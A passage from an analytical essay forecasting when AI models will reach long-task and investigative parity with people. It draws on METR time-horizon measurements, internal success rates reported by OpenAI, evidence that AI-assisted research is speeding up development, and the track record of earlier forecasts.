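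The shortage of long tasks matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's 50% horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, nearly as many as Mythos Preview would need to reach 40-hour tasks. Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks.

The wait also depends on the success rate required. If k is 1, reaching 99% takes about 4.6 more doublings than reaching 80%, or about a year and a half longer at four months a doubling.

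### From software to sensemaking

A public-health officer might need 40 hours to investigate an outbreak. That doesn't mean a model could do it in August 2027, even if the trend in the middle row continues. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways in which METR itself says its tasks differ from ordinary work, and most of them would make a difference to the officer:

- Software can score every task automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. Nobody has a program that recognises the right table for an outbreak.
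- The tasks involve no other agents. The officer has to deal with a chef who may be protecting his reputation.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. She can't telephone all sixty guests again each time she thinks of another question.
- Few tasks punish mistakes. If she wrongly blames the wholesaler, she may ruin a business and leave the real source in use.

METR has since tried to measure some of what was missing with a new set of evaluations, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the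 designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Those tasks are closer than most programming to schema building and weighing rival explanations, so the results support the view that people are still ahead at the later steps. Models have made some progress at designing tests, where METR rated the newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two rough grades aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, though, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

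### Success rates at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used companies' records of their own research to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks. He put it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores were 33 to 41 times as long.

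Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the problem, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would count as three hours could therefore take a specialist 18 minutes. A factor of three or four remains, probably because real work is messy.

OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This looks like rapid progress, while Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew slowly. Both can be true. Drawing METR's kind of curve through each pair of percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives:

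| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much more likely to complete a long task but remained unreliable on short ones. The calculation is rough because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on. If the October success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

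Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026 puts a 40-hour task 7.2 doublings away instead of 3.7, which makes the dates much later. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would reach a 40-hour task around March 2029 and a 160-hour task around November 2029. If it doubled every seven months, the dates would be the end of 2030 and early 2032. If the 80% horizon continued to grow as slowly as in the table, models would take more than ten years, but seven months of rough data is too little to predict that far ahead.

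Programming can be harder for models than analysis. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The analytical tasks may have been shorter, and OpenAI found that agents still had trouble with research judgment and planning experiments. But the figures are evidence against the assumption that models will master all software work before they can do any useful analysis.

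### Could progress slow down?

The trend might not last, even for software. If the gains from reinforcement learning don't extend to work that is hard to score, models could become excellent programmers but still be mediocre investigators, much like the agents behind the two rejected papers.

Spending could also limit progress. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning. It can increase that amount a hundredfold by moving computing power from other training. After that, reinforcement learning uses the whole budget and can grow only as fast as the budget does. If such a shift contributed to the shorter doubling times since 2024, progress should slow when the shift is complete.

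Both arguments have counterarguments. The grades for designing tests improved over the last year, so progress isn't confined to checkable tasks. Developers may also find better training methods, or ways to get more from the same computing power. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next twelve months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the study.

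People could also choose to slow AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called on the leading developers to do so voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. A trend in past results can't predict whether such an agreement would hold.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

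The argument for earlier dates is that models are helping to build their successors. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by an index of benchmark scores, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae reports that METR estimated that share at about 80%, with great uncertainty.

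If time horizons grew faster by the same factor, they would double every 2.1 months instead of every four. Models could then complete 40-hour software tasks by about January 2027 and 160-hour tasks by about May. If those models sped up progress further, later milestones would come even sooner, which is roughly why Kokotajlo and others now talk about 2027.

A small experiment makes some acceleration plausible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot covered only one task, and success at that task is easy to measure by timing the script.

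The evidence from Anthropic has similar limits. The index covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the improvement. The earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

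Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. Those who used its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from informal polls on Slack. A person who codes 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to decide what to try next.

Modest changes in the doubling time can move the forecast by months. If every doubling takes four months, models reach 160-hour tasks in April 2028. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they get there in November 2027. If each later one takes 10% longer, they get there in October 2028. The blogger thezvi also argues, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that small changes in acceleration can greatly alter when things happen. He puts the chance of a superintelligent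 system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that some people have overreacted to METR's findings.

Several of the most alarmed forecasters changed their minds within weeks of each other, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem. Mother Jones notes that they belong to a small community, and many were responding to the same METR report.

### The forecasters' record

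Predictions about benchmark scores have often been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up development by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was several times that, although it rests on one company's index.

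The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar experience. When the survey began on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed, passing the public's median and coming close to the other two with more than seven months left. Naam gives about four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three medians.

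The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so models would reach it in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every seven months. The experts may have expected the trend to slow sharply, or they may not have calculated what it implied.

Survey forecasts have also shifted quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Estimates that fall by 13 or 48 years in one year aren't a firm basis for planning. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also forecast nearer milestones, and saw at least an even chance that a model could download and fine-tune a language model on its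 own by 2028. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues were already training small language models repeatedly in 2026.

Some predictions about useful independent work have instead been too optimistic. Kokotajlo's group predicted in the original *AI 2027* forecast that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that such tasks were more than 100 times as long as the real research tasks models could complete reliably. Yet thezvi thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario. The group may therefore have overestimated how much a model could do alone and underestimated how much it would help the people using it.

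This record suggests that parity will come at different times for different kinds of sensemaking. A training case with an answer key, such as Sign of the Crescent, resembles a benchmark, so models could match trained analysts in 2027 or 2028, or may already do so without anyone having tested them. A live investigation, with unreliable sources and no answer key, is more like the work inside OpenAI and Google, so the dates from that work, roughly 2029 to 2032, are a better starting point. Parity would come later if judgment improves more slowly than research engineering, and sooner if AI-assisted research speeds up both.
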